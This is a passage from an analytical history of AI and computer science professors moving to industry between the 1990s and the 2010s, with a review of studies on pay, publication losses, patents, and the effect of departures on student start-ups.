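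### What Google and Yahoo wanted

By 2005 companies were competing for researchers again. Farber (2005), in *Yahoo's new search master*, described an "arms race" for scientists who knew about search and data mining. Yahoo put Prabhakar Raghavan in charge of a new research group. Kearns had heard an estimate that it would spend $100 million a year, about as much as AT&T Labs in its best years.

Yahoo hired from universities and from company laboratories. Andrei Broder, who designed algorithms for searching the web, came from IBM in November 2005 (O'Malley 2005, *Yahoo! Hires Search Expert*). Around the start of 2006, Yahoo hired Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who had founded a web research center at the University of Chile, to run laboratories in Barcelona and Santiago. Internet News' *Yahoo's Spanish Connection* describes plans for both laboratories to work with local universities. In July 2006, Yahoo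 hired Raghu Ramakrishnan, a database professor and co-founder of a data mining institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

When Yahoo hired Ramakrishnan, Raghavan said his expertise would be combined with "Yahoo!'s huge user base and data assets", according to UPI's *In Brief* (2006). The same data attracted social scientists. The Wall Street Journal's *Hoping to Overtake Its Rivals, Yahoo Stocks Up on Academics* (2006) described Yahoo as a "data-rich fantasy land" for economists, because they could watch millions of people in many markets. One recruit, Michael Schwarz, had spent five years as an assistant professor at Harvard and was working out how to protect women on a dating site from unwanted messages. IT World Canada reported that Yahoo added the Caltech economist Preston McAfee and the Columbia sociologist Duncan Watts in 2007. McAfee was on leave from Caltech, according to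 Flat World Knowledge's *R. Preston McAfee*. None of these three came from a computer science department, so the Taulbee Survey would not have recorded their moves.

Professors could take their expertise to Yahoo, but the company's data stayed there when they left. Sharing the data with universities was also risky, and the Journal's article mentions the privacy concerns that followed AOL's release of information about its users' searches that summer. Joining the company was often the practical way to study how millions of people behaved online.

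Google recruited senior academics too. Around 2007 it hired Hal Varian, who held a named chair at Berkeley. Open IT Strategies' *The new Borg* (2010) described the hire as somewhat surprising, since economists took such jobs less often than engineers did. Not long afterwards Google hired Fernando Pereira, who had led AT&T's machine learning department and then chaired computer science at the University of Pennsylvania. At Google he ran work on language understanding and machine learning. Of the 14 people Kearns lists from AT&T's two departments, four, all from the machine learning department, went to universities and later worked for Google or Microsoft. One of them, Yoram Singer, then returned to a university.

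Neither company published a count of the professors it hired.

### Andrew Moore and Google's Pittsburgh office

Carnegie Mellon tried to gain something from Moore's own move to Google. He had taught at the university since 1993 and ran a data mining laboratory of 30 students, programmers and faculty. In December 2005, Carnegie Mellon Today's *Carnegie Mellon Professor Chosen To Head Google Engineering Office in Pittsburgh* announced that he would run a new Google office in Pittsburgh.

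Carnegie Mellon had been courting Google for about 18 months. Two of its professors, Lenore and Manuel Blum, had got to know Google's founders through the ESP Game, in which pairs of players label pictures by trying to guess the same word. Lenore Blum then asked for a small Google laboratory on campus. When the dean, Randal Bryant, learned that Google was already trying to recruit Moore, the university and the company began working together, according to Carnegie Mellon's *A look back* (2015). Google's spokeswoman said the company chose Pittsburgh mainly because Moore wanted to stay there.

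Google had its own reasons for approaching him. Peter Norvig, its director of research, said that experienced people with a house and family kept turning down offers to move to California. With an office beside a university, Google could hire them where they lived. The office could also keep graduates in the city, as Blum wanted: "We have all these superstars and then we lose them."

Moore spent eight years at Google, where he worked on advertising, shopping and search. His research group, the Auton Lab, stayed at the university. In August 2014 he came back as dean. By then the office had hundreds of employees, and more than 500 Carnegie Mellon alumni worked for Google worldwide, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*. In 2005, at most about 50 alumni had worked there. Google had also grown enormously, so the office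 explains only part of the increase.

Moore returned with contacts at a large company and knowledge of how it worked, both useful to a dean. But he had been away for eight years, longer than a doctorate takes, so a generation of students went through the department without him as a supervisor.

### Enriched or drained

Ed Lazowska, a former chair of computer science at the University of Washington, was probably the movement's most enthusiastic defender. His department encouraged professors to take senior jobs at companies and nudged one into becoming the founding director of Google's Seattle office. When Steven Seitz took a two-year leave in 2010 to start a computer vision group there, Google gave $1 million to keep his university research going. Seitz later divided his time equally between Google and the university. Lazowska called this "a HUGE WIN in absolutely every way" in an email quoted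 in the University of Washington's *Chronicle of Higher Education on ties between academic CS programs and industry*.

Universities also got good research problems from companies, sometimes without anyone changing jobs. Lenore Blum asked Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, what problems her graduate students could solve. He said that programs posing as people were invading Yahoo's chat rooms. The Carnegie Mellon group responded with the CAPTCHA, a distorted word that people could read but computers at the time could not. Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and eBay later used such tests.

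Companies also gave universities money. Google began its research awards in 2005, and Vargas (2009) reported in *Google's Research Awards Program Update* that more than half of the applications received by mid-2009 had arrived in the previous year. Spector (2010) wrote in *Announcing Google's Focused Research Awards* that Google was making about 150 grants a year, paying for graduate fellowships and hosting professors on sabbatical, though he did not say how many professors it hosted. He also announced $5.7 million in larger, unrestricted grants, to be shared by 31 professors over two or three years. One went to Mitchell, who was back at Carnegie Mellon, and three colleagues there. Rashid put Microsoft's support for universities at about 15 percent of his laboratory's budget.

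These sums were useful but small. *Our first round of Google Research Awards for 2011* (Johnson, 2011) describes 112 awards worth a little over $6.75 million, or about $60,000 each. The median top-twelve department spent about $325,000 in outside research money per professor in 2002/03. A department that lost a professor with that much funding would have needed five or six average awards a year to replace it. The field as a whole fared better than the department, because a funding agency can give the departing professor's grants to somebody else, while Google's money was new.

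Money could not easily replace the time professors spent teaching. Morrisett and colleagues worried that professors with large company commitments would spend less time with their students and do less of the work that keeps a department running, such as recruiting. They had also heard of students who chose company-related topics partly to get more time with their advisers. Their evidence is anecdotal and concerns a later period, when company appointments were longer. The older arrangement of one day a week at a company probably did much less harm.

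The gains and losses also fell on different departments. Washington and Carnegie Mellon had company offices nearby, so professors could work at Google and still come to campus, and their students could find jobs locally. The University of New Mexico, which lost Terran Lane to Google in 2012, had less to gain. *Why I'm staying in academia* (Simply Statistics, 2012) counted Lane among three computer science professors who had recently published farewell posts when leaving for Google. They complained about the difficulty of having an impact, narrow specialization, scarce funding and growing workloads. Closer ties to companies might have made it easier to have an impact and find funding, but a colleague's departure would add to the workload of those who stayed.

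A Google spokesman told the *New York Times* that many professors who joined the company had returned to their university posts (Metz 2019). Moore said the same about Carnegie Mellon's faculty. Both had an interest in saying so, and neither said what share of the professors had returned. The Taulbee Survey did not record that share either.

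## What happened to the research of those who moved: studies of career records

Since 2021, three research teams have traced the careers of tens of thousands of AI and computer science researchers to learn what usually happened to people's research after they joined a company. Two of the teams measured output and found that people who joined companies published roughly 60 percent fewer papers afterward. There is weaker evidence that they also changed what they worked on. Most of the moves happened after 2010, and none of the studies covers the 1990s.

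### Reconstructing a career

Papers usually list each author's employer. If someone's papers list a university until 2004 and IBM from 2006, that person probably moved around 2005. A program can apply this reasoning to a whole field. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues used it to follow 60,701 AI researchers between 2000 and 2020, of whom 4,751 moved from academia to industry.

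Matching career records by name causes mistakes. A study may treat two people called Wei Zhang, one at a university and one at Microsoft, as one person who keeps changing jobs. It may also count someone who signs as "M. Silva" at a university and "Maria Silva" at a company as two people, one of whom stopped publishing.

Some authors list two employers, so the researchers need a rule for deciding which one counts. A doctoral student who publishes work from a summer internship at Microsoft may also list the company on that paper, and then seem to have left academia and come back.

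The most serious problem with tracing careers through papers alone is that people who stop publishing are missing from the data after their last paper. A professor who joins a start-up and never writes another paper looks the same as one who retired, so these studies mostly find the movers who kept publishing. Jurowetzki and colleagues also dropped anyone they could follow for less than five years or whose last paper appeared before 2015. A professor who left for a company in 2000 had to publish a paper in 2015 or later to stay in the sample, which makes the study a poor guide to the dot-com boom.

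Employment records largely solve this problem, because a researcher who stops publishing stays in the data with zero papers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched authors to US Census Bureau data on people's employers and quarterly pay, and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. They looked for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, then checked whether those people had worked there within two years of its publication. This matched 63 percent of author-paper pairs.

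In the Census data, Akcigit and colleagues assigned each person to their highest-paying job and counted every employer other than a college or university as industry, including hospitals. The data exclude consulting income, so they don't show which professors spent one day a week at a company.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used online job profiles. They collected nearly 900,000 author names from 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023 and found usable profiles for about 150,000. People write these profiles themselves, and someone who retired before such sites became popular probably never made one.

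### Pay and departures in the 2000s

The Census data give the best available figures on pay. The table shows AI researchers' annual earnings in 2015 dollars, and the percentile rows show what someone near the top of each group earned.

| | Industry, earlier | Academia, earlier | Industry, later | Academia, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average man (2001–2010, 2011–2021) | $120,000 | $99,000 | $158,000 | $93,000 |
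| Average woman (same years) | $88,000 | $79,000 | $113,000 | $77,000 |
| 90th percentile (2001, 2021) | $236,000 | $184,000 | $517,000 | $186,000 |
| 99th percentile (2001, 2021) | $595,000 | $301,000 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 |

In the 2000s, the average man in industry earned about 21 percent more than the average man in academia, and the average woman 11 percent more. In the 2010s, the gaps were 70 percent for men and 47 percent for women. In 2001, the gap was large only at the very top of the market, with industry paying about twice as much as academia at the 99th percentile. The high salaries that companies now pay AI researchers are therefore a poor guide to why people left academia around 2000.

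However, 2001 came after the crash. The Census data count stock options as pay when people exercise them, and options had been worth much more in 1999. The gap was probably wider at the height of the boom, at least for people who joined companies whose stock rose.

Few academics moved to industry in any one year. At the start of the data, about 1.4 percent of AI researchers in academia did so annually. The rate reached 2.2 percent in 2010 and 3.4 percent in 2021. The department surveys covered different people but also showed small losses. In 2000/01, 1.2 percent of all computing faculty, and at most 1.7 percent of those on the tenure track, took nonacademic jobs.

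Younger researchers were much more likely to move to industry. The early rate was 3.1 percent for those under 40 and 0.6 percent for older ones. The younger group includes postdocs and some doctoral students on university payrolls, so established professors must have left at well below the overall rate.

About 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later, according to Akcigit and colleagues, so at most about 30 percent had returned to a university. These figures cover 2001 to 2021, but the return rate may have been higher in the early 2000s, when AT&T and other companies were cutting their laboratories.

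Using the job profiles, Miserocchi and colleagues found that 39 percent of people who finished a PhD in 2005 were in industry three years later. This is close to the department surveys' figure of 41 percent for 2004/05 graduates whose first jobs were in industry. Only 5 percent of the 2005 group worked for one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), while 26 percent had tenure-track jobs. Among 2020 graduates, 11 percent worked for one of the six companies and 15 percent had tenure-track jobs.

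### Whom companies hired

Jurowetzki and colleagues found that highly cited researchers were more likely to move to industry, as were those who worked on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that came to dominate AI after 2012. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a follow-up study using a larger database, also found that young, highly cited people from leading institutions were the most likely to move. According to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay by other researchers, the follow-up's model estimated that a top-cited researcher five years into a career was 100 times more likely to leave the next year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. This compares two extremes, so we can infer little from it about the typical person who left.

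Companies may have been choosing people for their publications, or people who already wanted a company job may have been writing more AI papers. Miserocchi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its referee reports and rejected submissions. Acceptance depends partly on luck for papers with middling scores, so the researchers compared about 5,800 first-time submitters whose papers were accepted with 12,000 whose papers were rejected. They gave more weight to rejected submitters whose scores and careers resembled those of the accepted ones.

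Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six large companies by about 3 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points in the third year, and was about 2 points for other academics. A publication therefore helped people get hired by these companies, perhaps because the companies were responding to publications. The experiment covers submissions from 2017 to 2020, when companies were competing for AI researchers much harder than in 2000.

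Before leaving academia, the movers whose output Akcigit and colleagues analyzed wrote about 2.1 papers a year, compared with 3.4 for researchers who moved between academic jobs, and earned about 37 percent less. Many were probably postdocs or other junior staff. The study counted moves to any employer outside academia, and companies can hire many ordinary researchers while also competing fiercely for a few highly cited people.

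### Difference-in-differences

The studies estimate the effect of a move with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Suppose some researchers join companies and others move to another university, with these invented results:

| Group | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a company | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Changed universities | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

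After the move, the company group wrote half a paper less than the university group, but this gap understates the effect of joining a company because the company group used to write more. The company group's output fell by two papers from its own earlier level, though some of that drop may come from the disruption of moving. The university group also moved, and its output fell by half a paper. Subtracting that from the company group's drop leaves 1.5 papers, the estimated loss from joining a company rather than another university.

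This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if they had all moved to universities. The assumption can easily fail. For example, companies might have hired people who normally wrote two papers a year just after an exceptional year in which they wrote four. These people would probably have gone back to two anyway, but the estimate would still be −1.5, even though the companies had not reduced their output.

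Researchers can partly check for this by testing whether the groups' trends already differed before anyone moved. Akcigit and colleagues found no clear sign of such a difference in papers or patents. They also left out the year just before each move, because people looking for a job may already be working differently.

The check gave less support to the estimate by Miserocchi and colleagues, because people who later joined the large companies had already been increasing their output faster than people who later took tenure-track jobs, especially in AI. Miserocchi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the loss could be too large, if the people who joined companies had been publishing more in order to get hired, or too small, if those people's output would have kept rising at a university.

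### Papers, patents and citations

The two studies used quite different data but found similar drops in publishing:

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where movers went | Any US employer outside academia | Six large technology companies |
| Comparison group | People who moved between academic jobs | People who moved to tenure-track jobs |
| Years of the moves | 2004–2018 | About 2005–2018 |
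| Time after the move | 3 years | 5 years |
| All papers | −65% | −57% |
| AI papers | not separated | −46% |
| Other computer science papers | not separated | −65% |
| Patents | +530% | not measured |

Output fell gradually in both. In the Census data, it was about 25 percent lower in the year of the move, 49 percent lower a year later and 65 percent lower after three years. Some of the early papers must have reported work finished at the university, so annual publication counts right after a move understate the eventual loss.

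The percentage increase in patents is so large partly because the researchers who moved had few to begin with. They had averaged 0.06 patents a year, so a 530 percent increase brings them to about 0.38, a gain of about a third of a patent a year. Their papers fell from about 2.1 a year to 0.7. The patent estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 1,700 percent.

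Miserocchi and colleagues compared the company recruits with reasonable but not ideal groups. New assistant professors have to publish to get tenure, which may have raised the comparison groups' output. This can't explain the whole difference, because the recruits' own output also dropped sharply and stayed low.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that these moves reduced the number of published papers by about 1,050 a year in AI and 1,978 a year in the rest of computer science. Earlier trends pose the same problem for this estimate as for the percentages, and the estimate also assumes that nobody else would have done the missing work.

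Citations are harder to interpret. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched movers with similar researchers who stayed in academia and compared their citation rankings. The movers' ranking rose at first, then slowly declined. The 2025 follow-up found that movers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact.

Miserocchi and colleagues found that before moving, about 26 percent of the company recruits published something in a given year that other people cited within three years. Five years after the move, that share was 11 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. But their chance of producing AI work in the top tenth by citations rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 0.8 percent, while their chance of producing such highly cited work in the rest of computer science fell by the same amount.

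These results can all be true. A researcher who used to publish three papers a year and now publishes only the best one will have more citations per paper but may have less influence overall. Companies may also prefer to publish work that makes them look good. Researchers at a large company can cite each other, and Miserocchi and colleagues had not yet separated those citations from outside ones.

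Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that academic teams produced more novel papers and industry teams more influential ones, with the same trend in data going back to 1995. This suggests that published industry research already differed somewhat from academic research when the seed-corn alarm returned. It doesn't show that moving to a company changed anyone's work, because here too, different kinds of people may have chosen each sector.

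### Did the work itself change?

Researchers who published fewer papers after moving may have been doing different research, or similar research that they didn't publish. The increase in patents is some evidence of more commercial work, but companies also employ lawyers to look for patentable ideas, and a professor with the same idea might never have applied for a patent.

Before the move, the company recruits published about 0.49 papers a year at the 89 conferences, and 43 percent of those papers were in AI. Subtracting the estimated losses leaves about 0.21 papers a year, of which 54 percent are in AI. Their published work therefore shifted towards AI, but this shift was much smaller than the fall in their total output, and they published fewer AI papers than before.

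Within AI, the losses were largest in computer vision and at general AI conferences, and smallest in language processing. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that most of the decline came from companies keeping research private, and that language research declined less because companies had the necessary data and computing power. This is plausible, but conference categories are so broad that a researcher who stops studying how children learn grammar and starts improving a company's search engine may still publish at the same language conference.

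Companies may also hire people who were about to change the direction of their work anyway. If a professor is bored with theory and wants to build products, that is a reason both to join a company and to write fewer papers. Comparing that professor with one who moved to another university doesn't remove the problem, because only the first wanted to build products. Matching the two on earlier output doesn't help much either if the first professor's interests changed suddenly.

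The ICLR experiment can't solve this on its own. In principle, researchers could follow authors who joined companies because they got lucky with the referees, and see what they worked on afterwards. But an accepted paper also affects a person's academic prospects and later publications, so any difference wouldn't be due to the company job alone.

The best-supported conclusion is that people who moved to companies made much less of their research public. Some changed subject because of the job, as David Heckerman did at Microsoft, but the career records don't show how common this was.

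### What the later results mean for the years before 2010

Little of the evidence on output comes from the 2000s, and neither output study reports separate results for that decade. The Census analysis starts with moves in 2004. Its data include about 6,000 academic AI researchers around 2005 and 11,000 around 2015, and the share leaving each year also grew. Multiplying the number of researchers by the share leaving suggests that only about a quarter of the moves happened before 2010. The job-profile study required five years of data before each move, and its publication records begin in 2000, so it can't cover moves before about 2005.

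There is some direct evidence that industry researchers were already publishing less than academics in 2001. According to Akcigit and colleagues, 48 percent of AI researchers worked in industry that year, but industry produced only 27 percent of AI papers, or about 40 percent as many per person as academia. By 2019, industry had 68 percent of the researchers and around 32 percent of the papers, and the per-person figure had fallen to about 22 percent. Many of these industry researchers had gone straight into ordinary development jobs, so the gap is not the effect of moving.

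The effect of moving also depended on where people went. A professor who joined Microsoft's laboratory in the 1990s could probably keep publishing at close to their previous rate, but one who joined a start-up had much less time and reason to write papers. If Rashid was right that start-ups took far more professors than Microsoft did, the average drop in publishing among those who moved around 2000 may have been large, even though the best-known laboratories published a lot.

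The departures would have had little direct effect on the field's output, even if each person who left published far less afterward. In 2000/01, 64 people left computing departments for nonacademic jobs. If each had published as much as the later movers and then cut back by 65 percent, the total loss would have been under 90 papers a year. After ten years of departures at that rate, the loss would have been under 900 papers a year across all of computer science, and smaller if some people returned to universities. Any large effect on what the field studied must have come in other ways, such as through the students these professors no longer supervised or through other researchers taking up the problems that companies were working on.

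## What happened to the students left behind: the study of departing AI professors

Professors who leave for companies may affect their field mostly through the students they no longer teach. The finance researchers Gofman and Jin (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They found that after AI professors left for industry, graduates of the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The study measures start-ups rather than research, but it also provides a rare count of AI professors who left from 2004 onwards.

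### Finding the professors

According to the July 2022 manuscript of their article, Gofman and Jin found the departures by first searching Google for LinkedIn profiles that mentioned both a professorship and a field of AI. They also looked up 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or served on committees for three large AI conferences between 2008 and 2018. This produced 14,532 profiles, of which 4,086 remained after they excluded adjunct, clinical and research professors. They then checked each profile for a move from a university to a company, or for a company job held alongside a university one.

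The study found 211 AI professors at North American universities who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Seventy kept a university post. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12.

The count leaves out many researchers who were not on the tenure track. Metz reported that Uber hired 40 people from one Carnegie Mellon robotics laboratory in 2015, but the manuscript's count includes only six professors who went to Uber from all universities. A company could take much of a laboratory without taking many professors, as in Carnegie Mellon's earlier quarrel with Microsoft.

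Gofman and Jin checked their coverage against the AI faculty listed on four universities' websites, and had profiles for 71 percent of those listed. But the websites listed professors who still worked there, so the check is little help in estimating how many departed professors the search missed. Professors who left early were probably the hardest to find, partly because the conference lists start in 2008.

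### How many left, and when

An early version of the study, from 2019, had slightly more departures and far fewer start-ups. Metz reported its counts of professors, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarized its results on start-ups.

| | 2019 version | 2022 manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Departures, 2004–2018 | 221 | 211 |
| Left completely | 153 | 141 |
| Kept a university post | 68 | 70 |
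| Departures in 2018 | 41 | 40 |
| Departures from Carnegie Mellon | 17 | 16 |
| Student founders | 363 | 504 |
| Their AI start-ups | 177 | 432 |
| Estimated fall in founders | 13% | about 5% |
| Estimated fall in money raised | 22% (first round), 28% (series A) | 20% (all early rounds) |

The small differences in departures probably reflect corrections to individual records. Classifying people was sometimes difficult. In *The AI brain drain*, Gofman (2021) counted close to 90 of the 211 professors as start-up founders, but the count a year later was 62.

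All versions of the study show that departures increased. Only 26 of the original 221 departures took place from 2004 to 2009, about four a year, and the 2022 manuscript lists one in 2004. More AI professors left in 2018 than in those six years combined. The number then dropped to 33 in 2019, according to updated figures in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021).

Few AI professors therefore left in the 2000s, and departures became common only later. Even if the search missed half of the early leavers, only about nine a year would have left across North America. The manuscript's averages for 2004 to 2014 imply that a typical university lost about 0.6 percent of its AI professors a year, including those who left only part-time. That is half the 1.2 percent of all computing faculty who took nonacademic jobs in 2000/01. But the data begin after the dot-com crash, so AI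 professors may have left more often in the late 1990s.

The early leavers also accounted for less of their universities' research. At universities that lost AI professors, those who left had received about 5 percent of the AI faculty's citations between 2005 and 2011, compared with almost 19 percent in 2018.

### Linking start-ups to universities

Gofman and Jin found start-ups in Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and counted a company as AI if its keywords included terms such as machine learning, robotics or computer vision. They looked for founders who had received their highest degree from one of 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and started the company afterwards. They counted each founder towards the university that awarded that degree.

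On average, founders started their companies 2.4 years after graduating. About a quarter had PhDs, a third had master's degrees other than MBAs, and another quarter had only bachelor's degrees. As far as the data show, nearly a third did not earn their highest degree in computer science or another scientific or technical subject, so many of them may never have taken a class with an AI professor.

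Gofman and Jin calculated the share of each university's AI professors who left each year, then averaged these shares over several years. If a university with ten AI professors lost none in 2007, one in 2008 and none in 2009, its shares would be 0, 0.1 and 0, and their average would be 0.033. For students who graduated in 2013, this average covers departures four to six years before graduation.

They then estimated this equation:

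ln(1 + N) = α + θ + βD + φR + ε

N is the number of AI founders among a university's graduates of one year, and D is the average share of AI professors who left in the years before. The term α is the same for all universities in a given year and adjusts for changes that affected them all, such as recent graduates having had less time to start a company. The term θ is constant for each university and adjusts for lasting advantages, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley. R is the computer science department's ranking, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. If β is negative, universities that lost a larger share of their AI professors later produced fewer founders than expected from their own record and the general trend.

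The logarithm makes the effect proportional, and they added one to N because zero has no logarithm. At least half of the 756 combinations of university and year had no founders, and the average was 0.67 founders per university per year.

### Fewer founders and less money

Professors' departures in the six years before graduation were associated with fewer students becoming founders (β = −2.29, SE = 0.98). When Gofman and Jin separated the departures by tenure and timing, only those of tenured professors four to six years before the students graduated had a clear effect (β = −3.90, SE = 1.07).

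The most recent graduates in the study finished in 2018, so this result is based on departures between 2004 and 2014. It excludes the 80 departures of 2017 and 2018, which were more than a third of the total. This makes the result more relevant to the 2000s than the overall trend suggests, but also means it is based on a small number of professors.

Gofman and Jin describe the effect as a drop of nearly 5 percent in founders (3.90 × 0.012, or 0.047) when the departure measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. But this is the drop in one plus the number of founders. At the average of 0.67 founders per graduating year, it amounts to about 0.08 fewer founders, or 11 percent. The 13 percent in the 2019 version may therefore be closer to this result than it looks, depending on how they calculated it.

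A standard deviation is also only about a quarter of one professor at a university with seven AI professors, the average number. Another version of the regression is easier to interpret because it uses only whether a university lost any tenured AI professors in the period. Losing at least one was associated with a 20 percent drop in the number of founders plus one. A university that would otherwise have produced three founders in a year would produce about 2.2. That seems like a large effect for the loss of one or two professors, so other explanations need careful consideration.

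Gofman and Jin ran a similar regression on each start-up's early funding, up to and including the first large round (series A). A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation was associated with a 20 percent drop in this funding, or $1.66 million from an average of $8.32 million. In the manuscript's introduction, they write that more recent departures had no significant effect on funding, but their results show a drop of 17 to 19 percent associated with departures of tenured professors one to three years before graduation.

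The funding estimates come from only 238 pairs of founders and start-ups, spread over many universities and cities. One estimate implies that a typical increase in departures by untenured professors raised funding by more than half. It is not statistically significant and is almost certainly noise, but it shows how little data there is.

### The case for lost teaching

Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI. Tenured professors usually have larger laboratories and more students than assistant professors, so their departures should do more damage, and the results suggest that they do. Some assistant professors may also have left because they were denied tenure.

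The type of knowledge seems to matter too. The estimated effect was about six times as large for deep learning professors as for other AI professors. It was also concentrated in the ten top-ranked computer science departments and close to zero elsewhere. Founders with master's degrees or PhDs accounted for most of it, and there was no clear effect on those with only bachelor's degrees. Deep learning would probably not matter so much if students had mainly lost general advice about leadership.

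Their argument from timing is weaker. Gofman and Jin say that professors who left four to six years before students graduated had mostly gone before those students enrolled and so taught them nothing, while professors who left later had passed on some knowledge. This is true of most bachelor's students. But a PhD often takes five or six years, so a professor who left four years before graduation would have left early in the program, perhaps just as the student was choosing an adviser. Master's programs last only one or two years, so their students would usually miss even a professor who left three years before graduation.

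Gofman and Jin tried to address this by dropping founders with master's degrees from the funding regression. The effect of recent tenured departures was then no longer significant, which they took as support for their explanation. But the estimate had grown in magnitude, from −7.9 to −11.1, and lost significance because the smaller sample of 138 made it less precise.

If students suffered because they lost a teacher, a good replacement should help. Gofman wrote in 2021 that when universities replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, there was no measurable effect on start-ups. The damage was worse when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university. This would mean the harm depends on how easily departments can hire, which is roughly the seed-corn argument. Departments hired many more new PhDs after the dot-com crash, so they may have found it easier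 to replace the few AI professors who left in those years.

Gofman also found, to his surprise, that students did worse when professors kept a university post than when they left completely. He suggested that these professors were distracted and that their universities could not give their posts to anyone else. But he noted that the most prominent professors were also the most likely to keep a post, so their universities may have had more to lose. This is some evidence against the view that joint appointments are a harmless compromise. The 2022 manuscript, however, leaves out both this result and the one on replacements.

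### Other explanations

Gofman and Jin consider it unlikely that a local slump both led professors to leave and discouraged students from starting companies, because 87 percent of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. They also report that the departures affected these founders more than those who stayed in their university's city.

That comparison depends on which departures are counted. With all departures over six years, only founders who moved away were clearly affected. With only tenured departures four to six years before graduation, the estimates were −2.8 for founders who moved and −2.1 for those who stayed. So few founders stayed that −2.1 implies a loss of roughly a third of them, compared with about a tenth of those who moved. Local causes, including the loss of a professor's contacts with nearby investors, may therefore matter more than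 Gofman and Jin allow.

They also checked start-ups in the rest of information technology, which a general problem at a university should reduce as well, and found no significant effect. But for early tenured departures, the estimate was −3.0 with a standard error of 2.4, not far from the −3.9 for AI start-ups, so the data can't rule out an equally large fall in both. The check is much more convincing for funding, where the estimate was close to zero for other start-ups and −18.9 for AI start-ups.

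Professors might also leave because their department is getting worse. The regression adjusts for a university's usual level and for its ranking, but the ranking might not reflect a department's slow loss of interest in AI. Gofman and Jin argue that AI professors left for higher pay, better data and more computing power, rather than because of problems at their universities. The effect is concentrated in top-ranked departments, which supports their argument, since few of those departments can have been in serious decline.

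Gofman and Jin tested whether good students avoided universities that had lost AI professors. They identified 424 winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships who worked on AI, and found no sign that fewer of them enrolled at these universities after the departures. This is reasonable evidence about the best PhD students, but the test doesn't cover master's students, who were a larger group among the founders.

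The possibility that professors drew students into companies is harder to dismiss. Gofman and Jin expected this to happen soon after a departure, not four to six years later. They also found that students launched no fewer start-ups when departed professors' own companies had raised more money for hiring. But a company office can take years to grow, as Google's did in Pittsburgh under Andrew Moore. Such an office could hire more potential founders in its fifth year than in its first, and would most likely open near a top department.

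The main result held when Gofman and Jin kept only the 27 universities that had at least five AI professors in 2004. They also got a similar result when they replaced the logarithm with a similar function that can handle zeros. A model designed for small counts would have been a better check, since so many of the observations are zero. The link between departures and later start-ups looks real, but the evidence that lost teaching caused it is only moderately strong.

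### Start-ups and research

Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, objected that students who don't start companies may still work in AI. "They just may be doing this in other ways," he told Metz. Founding a company is unusual. The 84 universities produced about 15 AI founders with PhDs per graduating year, while the AI Index reports that 65.7 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2019.

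The manuscript's best answer is that the remaining founders also raised less money, as one would expect if they knew less. It also argues that companies' demand for graduates would not take four to six years to respond to a professor's departure. Neither point is conclusive. If the strongest potential founders took good jobs instead, the weaker ones who remained would also raise less. To answer Graff Zivin properly, researchers would need to know what the graduates who did not start companies did instead.

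Start-ups are an even poorer guide to research. A student who gives up on founding a company might become a professor, so a professor's departure could reduce the number of start-ups but add to the supply of teachers. Or the student might learn less and do worse in either career. Gofman and Jin did not examine students' publications. When they presented the work in 2019, they listed the careers of AI students and the research of the affected universities as subjects still to study, according to Mishra and colleagues. A direct test would compare the publications of doctoral students whose advisers left for companies with those of similar students whose advisers stayed.

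The departures would have affected few students in the 2000s, even if the effect on each was large. About four AI professors left each year from 2004 to 2009. If each had been supervising five doctoral students, about 20 students a year would have lost an adviser, a tiny share of the field's doctoral students.

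## How machine learning took up company problems: the historical record

Departures to industry were probably too few on their own to change what a whole field studied, but university researchers can take up companies' problems without changing employers. Many machine learning researchers did so in the 1990s and 2000s. Papers from the time show fairly clearly how their questions and standards changed, but the reasons are harder to establish.

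### From right answers to accurate predictions

In the 1970s, machine learning researchers mostly wanted programs to find rules that people could read and recognize as correct. At Stanford, Bruce Buchanan's group wrote a program that learned from fewer than a dozen examples how certain steroid molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify substances. A chemistry journal published the rules, which Mitchell (2026) describes as the milestone in *Machine Learning*, a recorded talk on the field's history.

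Thomas Dietterich, who attended the field's first workshop in 1980, told Mitchell that researchers then believed each problem had one right answer. His programs often found a different rule that fitted the examples just as well, and he thought they had failed. He also recalled that researchers had no settled idea of a test set, a group of examples that the program doesn't see while learning.

A test set lets people compare programs without understanding how they work. Someone with 10,000 emails already sorted into spam and non-spam can train two filters on 8,000 of them and count each filter's mistakes on the other 2,000. This suits a company that wants to block spam and has no particular interest in a theory of it.

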